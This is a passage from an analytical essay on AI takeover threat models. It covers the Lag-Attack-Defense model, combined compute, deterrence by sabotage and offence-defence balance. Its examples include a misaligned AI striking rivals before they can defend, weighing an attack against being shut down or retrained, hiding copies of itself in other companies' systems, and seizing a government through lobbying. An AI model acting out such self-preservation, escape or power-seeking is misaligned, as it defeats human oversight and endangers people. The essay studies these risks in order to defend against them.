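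This may be correct, but it supports premise 4 more than premise 2, since it assumes that the AI systems end up on the same side. If they don't, other companies that had trained similar models could also run hundreds of millions of copies, which would help the defenders. AI systems would then outnumber people, or come close, without copies of the misaligned system outnumbering the other AI systems.

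### Combining against the leader

Whether the leading system could outweigh all the others together depends on how much computing power it holds and how efficiently it uses that power. Suppose it holds 40 percent of the world's AI computing power and gets *e* times as much useful work from each chip as the others do. Its share of the total effective effort is then 0.4*e*/(0.4*e* + 0.6). The table shows the result for this case and two smaller shares of computing power.

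| Leader's share of computing power | *e* = 2 | *e* = 10 | *e* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 9% | 50% |
| 10% | 18% | 53% | 92% |
| 40% | 57% | 87% | 99% |

A leader with 40 percent of the chips needs to be only 1.5 times as efficient as the others (*e* = 1.5) to equal them all combined, while a leader with 1 percent needs to be 99 times as efficient. We can't infer *e* from the ratios of task length in the last section, because a system that can handle longer tasks may be no more efficient at short ones.

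Under the formula, it also matters who controls the chips. If the others could cut the leader's share of computing power from 40 percent to 5 percent, a leader with an efficiency of *e* = 10 would have about 34 percent of the effective effort instead of 87 percent. The leader gains if some of the others stay out. With *e* = 2 and 40 percent of the computing power, its share of the effective effort would rise from 57 percent to 67 percent if a third of the others' computing power stood idle. In practice, much of that power would be busy serving customers when the contest began, and somebody would have to redirect it.

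A majority of the effective effort doesn't guarantee victory, since attacking may take much more effort than defending, or much less. The formula also assumes that a large amount of ordinary thinking can replace a small amount of excellent thinking, which is doubtful.

### Whether weaker minds add up

In *"Redundant" AI alignment*, the blogger quevivasbien describes a simple model in which each AI system has a capability, and the others can shut down a system that goes out of control if their combined capability is greater than its own. If their combined capability is only that of the best single defender, they can't stop the most capable system, however many of them there are. If capabilities add up, a large enough group can stop almost any system.

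Between these extremes, the model multiplies the sum of the capabilities of *M* cooperating systems by *M*^(−*c*), where *c* measures how much capability is lost through collaboration. *M* equal systems together are therefore *M*^(1−*c*) times as capable as one. If no capability is lost (*c* = 0), ten systems can match a leader ten times as capable as each of them. At *c* = 0.5 it takes 100, and at *c* = 0.8 it takes 100,000. If *c* is 1 or more, they gain nothing by cooperating.

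In quevivasbien's simulations, where each system has on average a 5 percent chance of going out of control, having many defenders works well while capabilities are similar. With 200 systems, the chance that one escapes is then almost certainly 1 percent or less. Once capabilities have spread far apart, that chance is quite likely to be above 10 percent, even with 200 systems. The simulations also draw each system's capability independently, which is optimistic if many systems come from the same few developers. The value of *c* is a guess too, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

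A chess game in 1999 tested how well weaker players can combine against a stronger one. Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, played over the internet against "the World", a team of more than 50,000 people who chose their moves by vote. They had a day to think about each move and advice from four strong young players. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves, but said he had never put so much effort into a game.

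The World was therefore far from 50,000 times as strong as one of its members, although it played much better than a typical voter could have alone. It was poorly organised in ways that AI systems could probably improve on. A majority could outvote the best analysts, and Kasparov could read the public message board where the World discussed its plans.

Extra players also help less in chess than they would in a contest over computer networks or factories. In chess, both sides start with the same pieces and make one move at a time, so extra players can only help choose the move. Extra defenders of a network or factory can guard more places at once and try more things in parallel. But the gap between Kasparov and the World's best analysts was small compared with the one in premise 2. Amateurs voting on moves would probably lose to a modern chess program from an equal start. They could beat it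 if it started with few enough pieces, which is a reason for defenders to concentrate on limiting the leader's chips and money instead of trying to outthink it.

### From intelligence to power

A common objection to premise 2 is that intelligence is not power. The most intelligent people rarely run countries, and many have lost to opponents with more soldiers. Bostrom would answer that the right comparison is between humans and other animals, not among people. Humans dominate the other animals because their brains have a slightly larger set of abilities, which let them build up knowledge and technology. But that took many thousands of years, so it is better evidence that a far more capable side wins eventually than that it wins quickly. An AI would have a head start, because it could begin with everything people have already written down and built.

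The leading system would still need to make things. Pimpale reports the criticism that a "wonderweapon" might require large amounts of power and slow physical experiments, and might not work in the field. For example, Bostrom notes that the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, employed about 130,000 people at its peak, the vast majority of them construction workers or building operators. Kokotajlo points out that the Soviet Union had spies inside the project and still took four more years to make a bomb. If a weapon takes 100 weeks to develop and 70 of them go on building and testing, even instant thinking would save only 30 weeks.

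The usual reply is that an attacker would choose weapons that avoid these physical limits. Pimpale notes that a cyberweapon needs only a computer, and a biological weapon only a laboratory. He expects an attacker to use the first method that works, because waiting would give competitors time to catch up. He thinks that method would probably rely on technology that people already foresee for the next 20 to 50 years. Karnofsky adds that AI systems without bodies could recruit human allies or operate robots remotely. Physical limits therefore seem to be a strong objection to a takeover within days by an AI that has to invent a new industry, but a weaker objection to a takeover by one that can use existing machines. Companies are likely to put AI in charge of more of these machines.

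The opponents of a misaligned AI would also begin with nearly all the weapons and money, and with the law on their side. Christiano made this point with rough figures in the comments on Grace's post. A team with a billion-dollar budget could become 1,000 times as productive and still be smaller than the world's militaries. A company that spends a hundred billion dollars would reach the same size with only a tenfold gain, so the comparison is less reassuring now. But Christiano also thought that if one firm came to dominate the economy, governments would be more likely to seize its assets by force than it would be to seize everyone else's. He was replying to a commenter who argued that a project wouldn't need to outgrow the whole economy if it could take over a well-chosen part, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere.

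In his 2021 review, Kokotajlo replies to Christiano that he was imagining a corporation, already controlled by its own AI, taking over the American government through lobbying, activism and "maybe some skullduggery" rather than going to war with it. If that worked, the AI would gain control of the government's weapons and laws without a battle. But the takeover would require time and the cooperation of many people, some of whom would have their own AI advisers.

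Nuclear weapons are the hardest obstacle to open conquest. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, write that it is "not at all clear" that a decisive advantage will be possible, because its holder would first have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level it could accept. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, argue that even a 95 percent effective first strike would not change the stakes, since an arsenal of 1,000 warheads would still have 50 left. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* agrees that undermining nuclear deterrence is "a high bar", but suggests that superintelligence might offer several ways to do it.

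These writers are mainly discussing states that control their AI. Retaliation could deter a misaligned AI only if it put the AI's goal at risk, and the loss of cities might not do so if the AI doesn't care about people. But as long as the AI depends on people to run power stations and chip factories, it has a strong reason to avoid a nuclear war. That reason weakens as robots take over more of the work.

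## How attack time, defence time and lag decide the outcome

A misaligned AI that can strike before the world has prepared doesn't need to be able to beat a fully prepared world. The previous section compared the strength of the two sides and left out timing. *The Polarity Problem*, by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, describes a model that is entirely about timing. They wrote it during a fellowship at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and posted a draft online for comments. It seems to have remained a draft, since the center's page *Cameron Kirk-Giannini* names a journal for their companion paper but not for this one.

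### Who finishes first

The Lag-Attack-Defense model has two power-seeking AI systems, a leader and a laggard, and the outcome depends on only four lengths of time. The leader has a reason to disable the laggard before it can interfere, which gives the laggard a reason to prepare a defence. An attack permanently disempowers any system without a defence in place and fails against any system with one.

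- Takeoff time (TT) runs from the moment an AI system comes into existence until it is pursuing its goals autonomously and is able to plan and carry out an attack or a defence.
- Lag (LT) is the time between the start of the leader's takeoff and the start of the laggard's.
- Attack time (AT) is how long a system needs after takeoff to plan and carry out an attack.
- Defence time (DT) is how long a system needs after takeoff to plan and carry out a defence.

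Suppose the leader's takeoff starts at time 0. The leader finishes takeoff at TT and can attack at TT + AT. The laggard starts at LT, finishes takeoff at LT + TT, and has its defence ready at LT + TT + DT. The leader wins if

TT + AT < LT + TT + DT,

and since TT is on both sides, this simplifies to

AT < DT + LT.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that takeoff time makes no difference to who wins, but this depends on their assumption that both systems take equally long. If the leader's takeoff lasts TT₁ and the laggard's lasts TT₂, the leader wins if AT < DT + LT + (TT₂ − TT₁), so a slower takeoff by the laggard has the same effect as a longer lag. For example, suppose an attack takes 30 days, a defence takes 10, and the lag is 15. If the takeoffs are equally long, the laggard is ready on day 25 of the attack and survives. If its takeoff lasts ten days longer than the leader's, it is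 ready on day 35 and loses. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention that aligning a system may make it slightly less capable. If so, the defensive AI would tend to be the slower one.

Rearranging the original condition shows that the laggard survives only if AT − DT is greater than LT. The defence must therefore take less time to prepare than the attack, by more than the lag. If the lag is eight weeks, the laggard can't survive any attack that takes less than eight weeks to prepare, however quickly the laggard can prepare a defence.

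The laggard's position gets worse as AI systems work faster, because attack and defence times shrink but the lag doesn't. In an example from the draft, attack takes 100 units of time, defence takes 50 and the lag is 51, so the laggard would be ready at 101, one unit too late. If both systems had fewer resources and everything took them 50 percent longer, attack would take 150 and defence 75, but the lag would still be 51. The laggard would be ready at 126 and survive. The draft uses this example to argue for limiting the resources that AI systems can reach. But if defence takes longer than attack to begin with, slowing both down doesn't help the laggard.

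### Probabilities for made-up inputs

Nobody knows the values of AT, DT and LT. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein offer two ways to turn guesses about them into a probability that the leader wins (a unipolar outcome). The simpler way is to compare only their order, from longest to shortest. The leader is certain to win if the lag is longer than the attack time, because it strikes before the laggard has finished takeoff. It is also certain to win if defence takes longer than attack. They give the example of someone who expects the lag to last months, attack and defence to take days, and defence to take about half as long as attack.

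| Order, longest first | Illustrative probability | Does the leader win? |
|---|---|---|
| LT, AT, DT | 0.70 | Yes |
| LT, DT, AT | 0.20 | Yes |
| DT, AT, LT | 0.01 | Yes |
| DT, LT, AT | 0.01 | Yes |
| AT, LT, DT | 0.04 | Maybe |
| AT, DT, LT | 0.04 | Maybe |

The four cases in which the leader is certain to win have a total probability of 0.92. This is a lower bound on the leader's chance of winning, because the leader might also win in the other two cases, where AT is the longest of the three times. For example, if AT is 10, LT is 8 and DT is 5, the leader wins because 10 is less than 8 + 5. If AT is still 10 but LT is 5 and DT is 3, the laggard survives because 10 is more than 5 + 3.

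The inputs were chosen to show how the method works, so it would be a mistake to quote 0.92 as an estimate of the chance that one AI will defeat the rest. The number also depends almost entirely on one of those inputs, since the three rows in which the lag is longer than the attack time together account for 0.91. Assuming a lag of months and an attack that takes days therefore largely determines the result.

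The other method gives each quantity a probability distribution. The draft's two examples use normal distributions, or bell curves, so DT + LT − AT is also normal. The leader's chance of winning is the chance that this total is above zero. With means of 60 for lag, 6 for attack and 3 for defence, the leader wins almost certainly. With means of 15 for lag, 30 for attack and 3 for defence, its chance is only about 0.003. These inputs are illustrations too. The examples also assume little uncertainty about each quantity, with standard deviations of 3 or less. If the standard deviations of the lag and the attack time in the second example were 10 instead of 3, the leader's chance would rise from 0.003 to about 0.2. The distributions should probably be wider still, given how little anyone knows about these quantities.

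The paper tentatively argues that the real values of attack time, defence time and lag favour the leader, because a cyberattacker has to find only one weakness that the defender has missed, at least when both sides have put little effort into looking, and because progress in jumps could create long lags.

### Whether an attack is worth the risk

In the simplest version of the model, the leader attacks as soon as it can. But an AI system that was unsure of winning would presumably weigh the risk, so the authors next assume that each system maximises its expected utility. Let *p* be the leader's own probability that an attack would succeed. It attacks if

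*p* × u(win) + (1 − *p*) × u(fail) > u(no attack).

So it holds back only if the loss from failing, compared with not attacking, is more than *p*/(1 − *p*) times the gain from winning. At even odds, the loss has to be larger than the gain. A leader that gave itself the 0.92 chance from the table would hold back only if the loss were more than 11.5 times the gain. If failing would leave it no worse off than not attacking, it would attack with any chance of success.

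The laggard's decision is easier, because being disabled is much worse than spending some effort on a defence. It should defend even if it has only a small chance of finishing in time. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore expect the leader to attack and the laggard to defend, unless failing carries a substantial penalty.

They suggest that other systems could refuse to trade with an attacker that failed, or retaliate against it. If a misaligned AI still runs on its developer's computers, the obvious penalty is that people would shut it down or retrain it. That could be a heavy loss, but the system may expect the same outcome if it does nothing, because people will eventually discover its goals or a newer model will replace it. The penalty would then deter it much less, since deterrence depends on how much worse failure is than waiting. A credible promise not to delete or retrain a system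 that behaves well would increase that difference.

The paper also proposes giving AI systems goals that make total victory less attractive, for example by having them care much less about the distant future. It suggests that changing what the systems believe and want may be more feasible than changing AT, DT or LT directly. This probably wouldn't help much with a misaligned AI, because a developer who could reliably install that preference could probably have installed better goals instead. It might still work as a partial safeguard if impatience were easier to train than good values.

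### Not knowing who leads, and having many rivals

The cases so far assume that each system knows whether it is ahead or behind. Suppose instead that a system is sure the gap is six months but thinks it is equally likely to be ahead or behind, and that an attack takes four months and a defence takes two. If the system is ahead, its attack beats a defending rival, since 4 is less than 2 + 6. If it is behind, its attack comes far too late. Its chance of beating a rival that defends is therefore only a half.

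The system's rival may also be ahead and preparing its own attack. In the model a system either attacks or defends, so one that spends its time on an attack has no defence if the rival strikes. Defending looks better because an attack is less likely to succeed and the system is more likely to need protection. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore recommend keeping AI systems uncertain about their position and their opponents' capabilities.

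This uncertainty would be realistic at first, since companies keep their strongest models to themselves. It might not last, because a leader that was far enough ahead could break into its rivals' networks to see what they had, or infer its position from how slowly they responded.

Having more rivals also favours defence. The leader must meet the condition AT < DT + LT separately for each rival to achieve a unipolar outcome, and dividing its resources among many targets makes each attack slower. If it had a 90 percent chance of defeating each of ten rivals, and these chances were independent, it would have a 35 percent chance of defeating all ten. Each rival also faces more potential attackers, which is another reason to have a defence ready.

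The chances would not be independent if the rivals used the same software or were copies of the same model, since one discovery could then defeat all of them. The paper therefore recommends a more varied population of AI systems, but acknowledges that variety could make it harder to align all the systems by one method. More projects would also make it harder for people to agree not to build dangerous systems, or to find and disable the ones that exist.

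The model also sets a low standard for the defence. An outcome is unipolar only if the leader defeats every rival, so it still counts as multipolar if the leader disables nine out of ten. The authors think multipolar outcomes tend to be safer for people, but the one remaining rival might also be misaligned, or able to protect only itself.

### What the model leaves out

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that the two systems can't avoid a fight by making a deal, even though fighting is wasteful and both would do better to agree in advance on a division that reflects their strength. They defend this assumption with an argument from the political scientist James Fearon, who showed that rational parties may still fight if they have private information that they benefit from misrepresenting, or if they can't trust each other to keep an agreement. For example, a laggard that gives up half its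 computers in exchange for peace becomes easier to attack, and the leader still gains by attacking.

If AI systems could make commitments they couldn't break, this reply would be much weaker. The leader and the laggard might then both survive, which is a good result for the laggard in the model. But people might get nothing, because the simplest thing for the two systems to divide up would be what people have now.

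In the model, the contest also happens only once, and a finished defence works forever. Real defences wear out as attackers find new weaknesses. If a defence had a 5 percent chance of failing each month, it would have about a 71 percent chance of failing within two years. But a longer contest would also let the defenders learn from each attempt and call for help, whereas in the model a single successful attack is final.

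The Lag-Attack-Defense model also makes the simplifying assumption that only the order of events matters. In the model, a laggard whose defence is ready one hour before the attack is safe, even if the leader is a thousand times as capable. The shape of takeoff has no effect in the model either, whereas Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that it matters. He imagined a leader six months ahead of its rival that needs nine months to reach the point where it drives most of its own improvement, and three more to become strongly superintelligent. The leader becomes strongly superintelligent three months before its rival reaches the first of those points, and Bostrom thought this would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage.

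One suggested remedy is to replace certain success or failure with a probability. If the two sides put resources C₁ and C₂ into the conflict, the leader's chance of winning might be C₁^m/(C₁^m + C₂^m), where *m* measures how strongly an advantage in resources affects the result. A leader with four times the resources wins 80 percent of the time if *m* is 1, and 94 percent of the time if *m* is 2. In this version, the outcome depends on how quickly each system grows, and takeoff time no longer cancels out.

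The model also leaves out people. The paper argues against extending it to them, because lag and takeoff time have no natural meaning for humans, and disempowering humanity would probably look more like a conventional war than a hack. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* uses bargaining theory for that case. He argues that information failures and commitment problems are especially likely between people and AI. For instance, both sides may misjudge their chances of winning because AI capabilities are hard to measure.

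In the model, defence starts only when the laggard finishes takeoff. This is the model's most important omission for the question of whether other AI systems could help, because people and weaker AI systems could be repairing software and guarding data centres years before anyone had built the leader. The paper counts this "defence head start" as a reduction in DT, but it could do more than that. If the necessary defences were already in place when the leader finished takeoff, the lag would no longer matter. So the condition AT < DT + LT is best read as describing a world that waits for an equally capable AI to protect it.

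### Striking before the leader is ready

A laggard might also attack instead of defending. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein consider the case where either system can do either. If the leader defends, the laggard's attack works only if its attack time plus the lag is less than the leader's defence time, because the leader started earlier. With a lag of 15 days and an attack that takes 30, the leader's defence would have to take more than 45 days. If the leader attacks, it strikes first, while the laggard is undefended. They therefore expect the laggard to defend unless it is nearly sure that the leader won't attack.

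The paper predicts that the leader will attack, on the grounds that a failed attack would leave it about as well off as a successful defence. This is plausible if failure has only minor consequences, but it would not be true if others imposed the heavy penalties that the paper recommends.

A laggard has a better chance if it acts during the leader's takeoff, because it may then only need to delay the leader rather than disable it permanently. If sabotage sets the leader back by S days, the leader wins only if AT + S < DT + LT. In the earlier example with values of 100, 50 and 51, a delay of two days would save the laggard. The saboteurs might not need an AI of comparable ability, since a missile can destroy a data centre however capable the model running there is. But if the delay is longer than the lag, the laggard becomes the new leader, which doesn't help anyone else if its own AI is misaligned.

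The obvious response for a project that expects sabotage is to hurry. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that choose between racing and safety, depending on the capability gap between them and how bad they think a catastrophe would be. Near parity, the usual result is Preemption, the paper's term for a world in which a race is the only stable outcome. If the states think a catastrophe would be worse than losing to their rival, other results are possible, including one in which both might stop if each trusts the other to do the same. A close race makes it less likely that one system will pull far ahead, but in this model it also makes restraint harder.

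Misaligned AI systems could face a similar pressure, as in Sotala's case of an AI that breaks away early because it has strong rivals. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) raises the possibility that one of two misaligned systems would move against people to gain resources or control before the other did.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose a stable standoff based on the threat of sabotage. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state makes a bid for dominance through AI, its rivals are in danger whether it succeeds or fails, because it will either control a superintelligence or lose control of one. The rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project by secretly degrading its training runs,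 launching cyberattacks or, as a last resort, bombing its data centres. If every state expects this response, the threat should deter them all from making such a bid.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that this already describes the situation between the leading AI powers, because sabotage is relatively easy. An American project to build superintelligence in the desert, for example, would be visible to satellites and vulnerable to attack, and the paper argues that China is unlikely to wait for it to finish. The United States seriously considered a similar attack in the early 1960s, to cripple China's nuclear programme. The paper also argues that without a threat of force, states would break any treaty to stop AI development.

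To maintain the standoff, states should tell one another in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see enough of what goes on inside them. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that this would be difficult. They describe preparing cyberattacks on data centres as a fairly well-defined technical problem, but class setting the thresholds for an attack and monitoring rival projects as "wicked problems", which have no clean solution.

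*Against racing to AGI* (2025) collects several objections. Deterrence works only if the key decision-makers already believe in it, and there is always a danger that one of them doesn't. It is also likely to be temporary, because chips and algorithms keep improving. If a dangerous system eventually needs only a small data centre, rivals may not find it in time. Hendrycks and colleagues don't seem to rely on the standoff lasting forever, since they hope it would give states time to grow richer and more cooperative, and then to develop superintelligence slowly under joint supervision.

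Another objection is that sabotage could escalate, possibly to nuclear war. *Against racing to AGI* argues that an unrestrained race also raises this risk, so the risk doesn't clearly count against deterrence when racing is the alternative. The objection would be stronger if states could agree to stop without threatening one another. Rendall and colleagues add that automated warfare could make crises much harder to manage, leaving less time to distinguish a limited attack on a data centre from the start of a war.

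Deterrence may make misalignment more likely. To stay competitive, each state would want AI systems that strongly favour its own side and police its rivals. *Against racing to AGI* warns that this could encourage the systems to seek power. Hendrycks and colleagues worry instead about the pressures of a race, and fear that officials would accept a 10 percent or greater chance of losing control rather than fall behind. They contrast this with the physicist Arthur Compton, who would accept at most a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere.

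MAIM also conflicts with one of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's recommendations. Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to see into one another's data centres, whereas Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein want AI systems to know less about their opponents. Which advice is better depends on whether the parties can make and keep agreements. If they can, knowing each other's strength may help them agree on terms. If they can't, the leader mainly learns that it is safe to attack. States have some practice at making agreements, so transparency between them could be worth the risk if they can keep what they learn away from the AI systems they are worried about.

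The threat of sabotage is also aimed at states, which have data centres and cities to lose. The threat gives a government a reason not to start a dangerous project, and sabotage might interrupt a training run before the system can resist. For an AI agent that is already loose, Hendrycks and colleagues turn to nonproliferation, which means keeping advanced chips and dangerous models out of the wrong hands. They warn that if even one powerful system gets out, there may be no way to regain control. Sabotage would then come too late, and everyone else would need defences that work against the escaped system.

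## Can weaker defenders protect against a stronger attacker?

A weaker defender can survive if preventing an attack takes far fewer resources than carrying it out successfully. The ratio between the two is called the offence-defence balance. If a successful attack takes three times the resources needed to stop it, an attacker with twice the defender's resources should still fail. If the ratio is reversed, even a defender with twice the attacker's resources should expect to lose.

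### What the optimists propose

LeCun expects the defenders to be ahead. In a 2024 interview with TIME, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he argued that developers should publish their models openly so that progress is fast and "the bad guys always trail behind". He said that if an AI system behaved badly, by accident or by design, "smarter, good AIs" would take it down, much as police and armies deal with dangerous people. The interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, and that nobody would have one if anyone could download a powerful AI. LeCun replied that many Americans own powerful weapons even though the police have the legal monopoly.

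He may be right about most badly behaved AI systems. But he doesn't answer premise 2, because he assumes the most capable system is a good one. Open publication also gives everyone the same models, so the bad actors would be behind only in money, chips and numbers.

*Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes a Facebook post, which LeCun marked as not really serious, suggesting that a malevolent artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI that can do most kinds of mental work, could be stopped by a narrow AI whose only skill was destroying it. The narrow AI wouldn't need to be smarter overall, because narrow systems can be superhuman at their one task, as a $30 chess toy is. If both AIs had the same computing resources, as LeCun assumed, the narrow one could devote all of its resources to the fight while the AGI was also busy taking over the world.

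The joke's serious point is that a defender can concentrate on one job. But chess has fixed rules and a board that both players can see. To destroy a hostile AGI, the narrow AI would have to find every copy of it and cope with tactics nobody had tried. The AGI could also build its own narrow systems.

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, proposes a network of laboratories in several democracies because he doesn't assume that good AI will stay ahead of rogue AI without one (*AI and Catastrophic Risk*, 2023). The laboratories would be independent nonprofits, funded mostly by governments, with the single mission of defending humanity against rogue AIs. Their rules would forbid them to seek military or economic dominance. They would share their progress with one another but keep much of it secret from everyone else, since a rogue AI could read anything on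 the internet. If one laboratory created a rogue AI by mistake, that AI would then face "several good AIs of at least equal capability".

Because the laboratories stay level by sharing, a rogue AI built inside the network might know the secret defences of all its members, and a training method that produced one misaligned system could produce others. Bengio himself warns that the defensive systems could go rogue too. The laboratories would also have to keep up with some of the richest companies in the world.

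Vitalik Buterin, who cofounded the Ethereum blockchain, has a programme that depends less on having the best AI. He set it out in "My techno-optimism", an essay that Fortune (2023) describes as a response to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen. He calls the programme d/acc, short for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration" (Buterin, 2025). It aims to speed up technology in general, but to favour technologies that help people defend themselves over those that help them cause harm, and technologies that spread power rather than concentrate it.

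Some defences of this kind work however capable the attacker is. A building's air filter will remove a new virus as well as an old one, and it makes little difference who designed the virus. Buterin is also encouraged that people have repaired damage done by earlier technology, such as smog, acid rain and the depletion of the ozone layer. But those problems built up over years, and people fixed them after seeing the harm. A fast attack by a misaligned AI might leave no time for that, so the defences would have to be in place beforehand.

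### Why well-behaved AI might not be enough

In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Byrnes (2022) argues that even powerful, well-behaved AGIs would fail to protect the world in many scenarios. Attacking may be easier than defending. People may not trust a good AGI enough to give it the access it needs, and its resources may be too limited. Defenders might also have to prevent bad AGIs from existing, which they can't do just by guarding their own computers.

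Byrnes doubts that better cyber security, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve these problems. The remaining options are extreme: people could forcibly prevent anyone from building AGI, rely on a friendly AGI that doesn't let people correct it, or build an enormous defence system after an AGI had caused a catastrophe. He thinks responsible people are unlikely to do any of these, and that an imperfect attempt could itself be disastrous.

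Trust is probably the hardest problem to overcome. An AGI with enough access to monitor and repair the world's computers could also take them over. If people limit its access, it may be too weak to stop a rival that nobody limits. But giving up the power to correct it would mean losing much of the control they wanted to defend.

Seth Herd suggests in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* that even if developers learned to build AGI that does what they intend, they might not dare to use it to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one, because that would come close to taking over the world. A government would be more likely to try, but with a greater risk of nuclear war. If nobody acts, AGIs that can improve themselves may spread until one causes a disaster.

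The law would also hold defenders back, as *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (otto.barten and Martin, 2025) points out. A defensive AI that does what its operators want has to obey the law, because they are liable for what it does. But a hostile AI can rob bank accounts, break into servers, and pay or blackmail people to help it.

How much a defensive AI could lawfully do depends on who runs it. A private security company can protect its clients' computers but has little right to interfere with anyone else's. The police have wider powers, but only on their own territory and only once somebody has broken a law. An army can act abroad but may start a war by doing so. A security service may also start one if its secret operations are discovered. An AI that took over the functions of a state would have the most freedom, but people would have to trust it with nearly everything.

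The law also gives defenders some advantages. They can spend money openly, hire staff, speak with authority and ask governments for help. If the owner of a misaligned AI wants it stopped, the owner can give them permission to act. Legal limits matter most when the owner thinks the AI is harmless, or wants it to take over, and the AI has not yet broken the law. The police would have a reason to act against an AI that broke into a bank, but might not have one against an AI that gained power through persuasion and ordinary contracts. Governments can change the law if they recognise an emergency in time.

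### The weakest domain

Defenders also have to cover several very different kinds of attack. otto.barten and Martin judge that no domain currently clearly favours defence.

| Domain | Balance now | How AI might help attackers | How AI might help defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Strongly favours offence | Designing new pathogens quickly | Faster detection and vaccines |
| Cyber | Moderately favours offence | Finding and exploiting software flaws | Automatic repair, proofs that code is correct |
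| Mass persuasion | Unclear, perhaps offence | Propaganda at scale | Checking claims and sources |
| Persuasion of individuals | Depends on context | Arguments tailored to one person | AI advisers that spot manipulation |
| Physical attack | Depends on context | Drones and new weapons | Surveillance, rapid response, hardened sites |
| Control of economic niches | Uncertain | Earning or stealing resources | Filling the niches first |

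The two writers call these ratings speculative and used AI to help write the study, so the table is more useful as a list of things to defend than as a measurement.

They hope that imperfect defences will cover each other's gaps, like slices of Swiss cheese whose holes don't line up. In their worked example, a fictional logistics AI passes its safety tests and then hides copies of itself in other companies' systems. Independent monitors notice unusual traffic and computing use, and people shut the AI down. But they also state a "single domain theorem", under which an attacker defeats the whole defence if it can win in one domain that is sufficient for takeover.

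The theorem is true almost by definition, but it is worrying only to the extent that an attack in one domain can succeed without help from the others. Suppose an attacker has a 10 percent chance of winning in each of six domains, independently. Its overall chance of success is 47 percent if winning in any one domain is enough, but 1 percent if it has to win in two particular domains.

Biology is the domain that most needs this scrutiny. In his later essay *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio rejects the idea that good AIs would win just by outnumbering bad ones, because a rogue AI could choose the kind of attack that most favours the attacker. It could develop a pathogen in secret and release it everywhere at once, before the defenders had a cure. He thinks people have seldom used biological weapons in war mainly because they might be infected themselves,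 a risk that would not deter an AI that wanted to eliminate humanity.

But a pandemic, like a nuclear war, could kill the workers that a misaligned AI still needed. The AI might therefore be able to cause a catastrophe with a biological attack alone well before it could take over that way.

### How more effort changes the balance

Where attackers now have the advantage, heavier investment on both sides could shift it to defenders. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) illustrate this with a wall along a border. A wall that covers half the border is easy to avoid. If the defender doubles its spending and covers the whole border, the wall becomes much more than twice as effective. France left its border with Belgium outside the Maginot Line, partly because of the cost, and Germany took advantage of the gap in 1940.

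They find a similar pattern in a model of ground invasion. At first, extra troops help an attacker mass its forces at weak points, but eventually the defender has enough troops to leave no weak points. They call this OD-scaling, because growing investment favours offence first and then defence.

Their model of cyber attacks is about zero days, which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender doesn't. Suppose a system has N flaws, and the attacker and defender put in enough effort to find A and D of them, neither more than N. If each side's discoveries are random and independent, the attacker can expect to end up with

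A × (N − D)/N

zero days. With 100 flaws and equal effort, the attacker expects 4.75 zero days if each side finds 5 flaws, 25 if each finds 50, and 0.99 if each finds 99. More effort therefore helps the attacker until both sides find half the flaws, and after that it helps the defender.

The expected number may not be what matters, because a single flaw could be enough to get in. Let *a* be the attacker's chance of finding any given flaw and *d* the defender's. The attacker alone finds it with probability *a*(1 − *d*), so its chance of having at least one zero day is

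1 − (1 − *a*(1 − *d*))^N.

The table shows the results for 100 flaws, along with the chance of having at least four.

| *a* | *d* | Expected zero days | At least one | At least four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 4.75 | 99% | 70% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 25 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 63% | 2% |
| 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 0.99 | 0.9995 | 0.05 | 5% | under 0.1% |

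If an attacker needs only one flaw to succeed, it still has a 63 percent chance of success when both sides have near-perfect tools for finding flaws. A defender that finds 99 percent of flaws is fairly safe only against an attacker that finds few of them. The defender has to find about 99.95 percent to be equally safe against an attacker that finds 99 percent.

Defenders do much better if an attack needs several flaws at once. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli cyber attack on an Iranian nuclear facility, exploited four zero-day flaws in Windows. If an attack needs any four flaws, raising both *a* and *d* from 0.05 to 0.99 cuts the attacker's chance of success from 70 percent to 2 percent. Building systems so that no single flaw gives an attacker control may therefore be as valuable as finding more flaws.

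The model assumes that no new flaws appear and that finding a flaw is as good as fixing it. In practice, developers keep writing new software, and many users are slow to install fixes. Garfinkel and Dafoe think that automated tools would decisively favour defence if they let defenders find a large majority of flaws faster than new ones arrived. They think the short-term effect could go either way, because better tools may help attackers first. But defenders benefit if both sides' tools tend to find the same flaws, since a flaw that both have found is no longer a zero day.

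For other kinds of attack, more investment may never start to favour defence. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has a 90 percent chance of hitting. If the attacker fires 10 missiles, one gets through on average. If it fires 1,000, about 100 do, even though the ship has fired 100 times as many interceptors. The ship can't keep adding interceptors, because they would get in one another's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave pathogens for later work, so we can't tell from their result whether more spending would favour defence in biology, where the need seems greatest.

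### Flaws that the defender can't find

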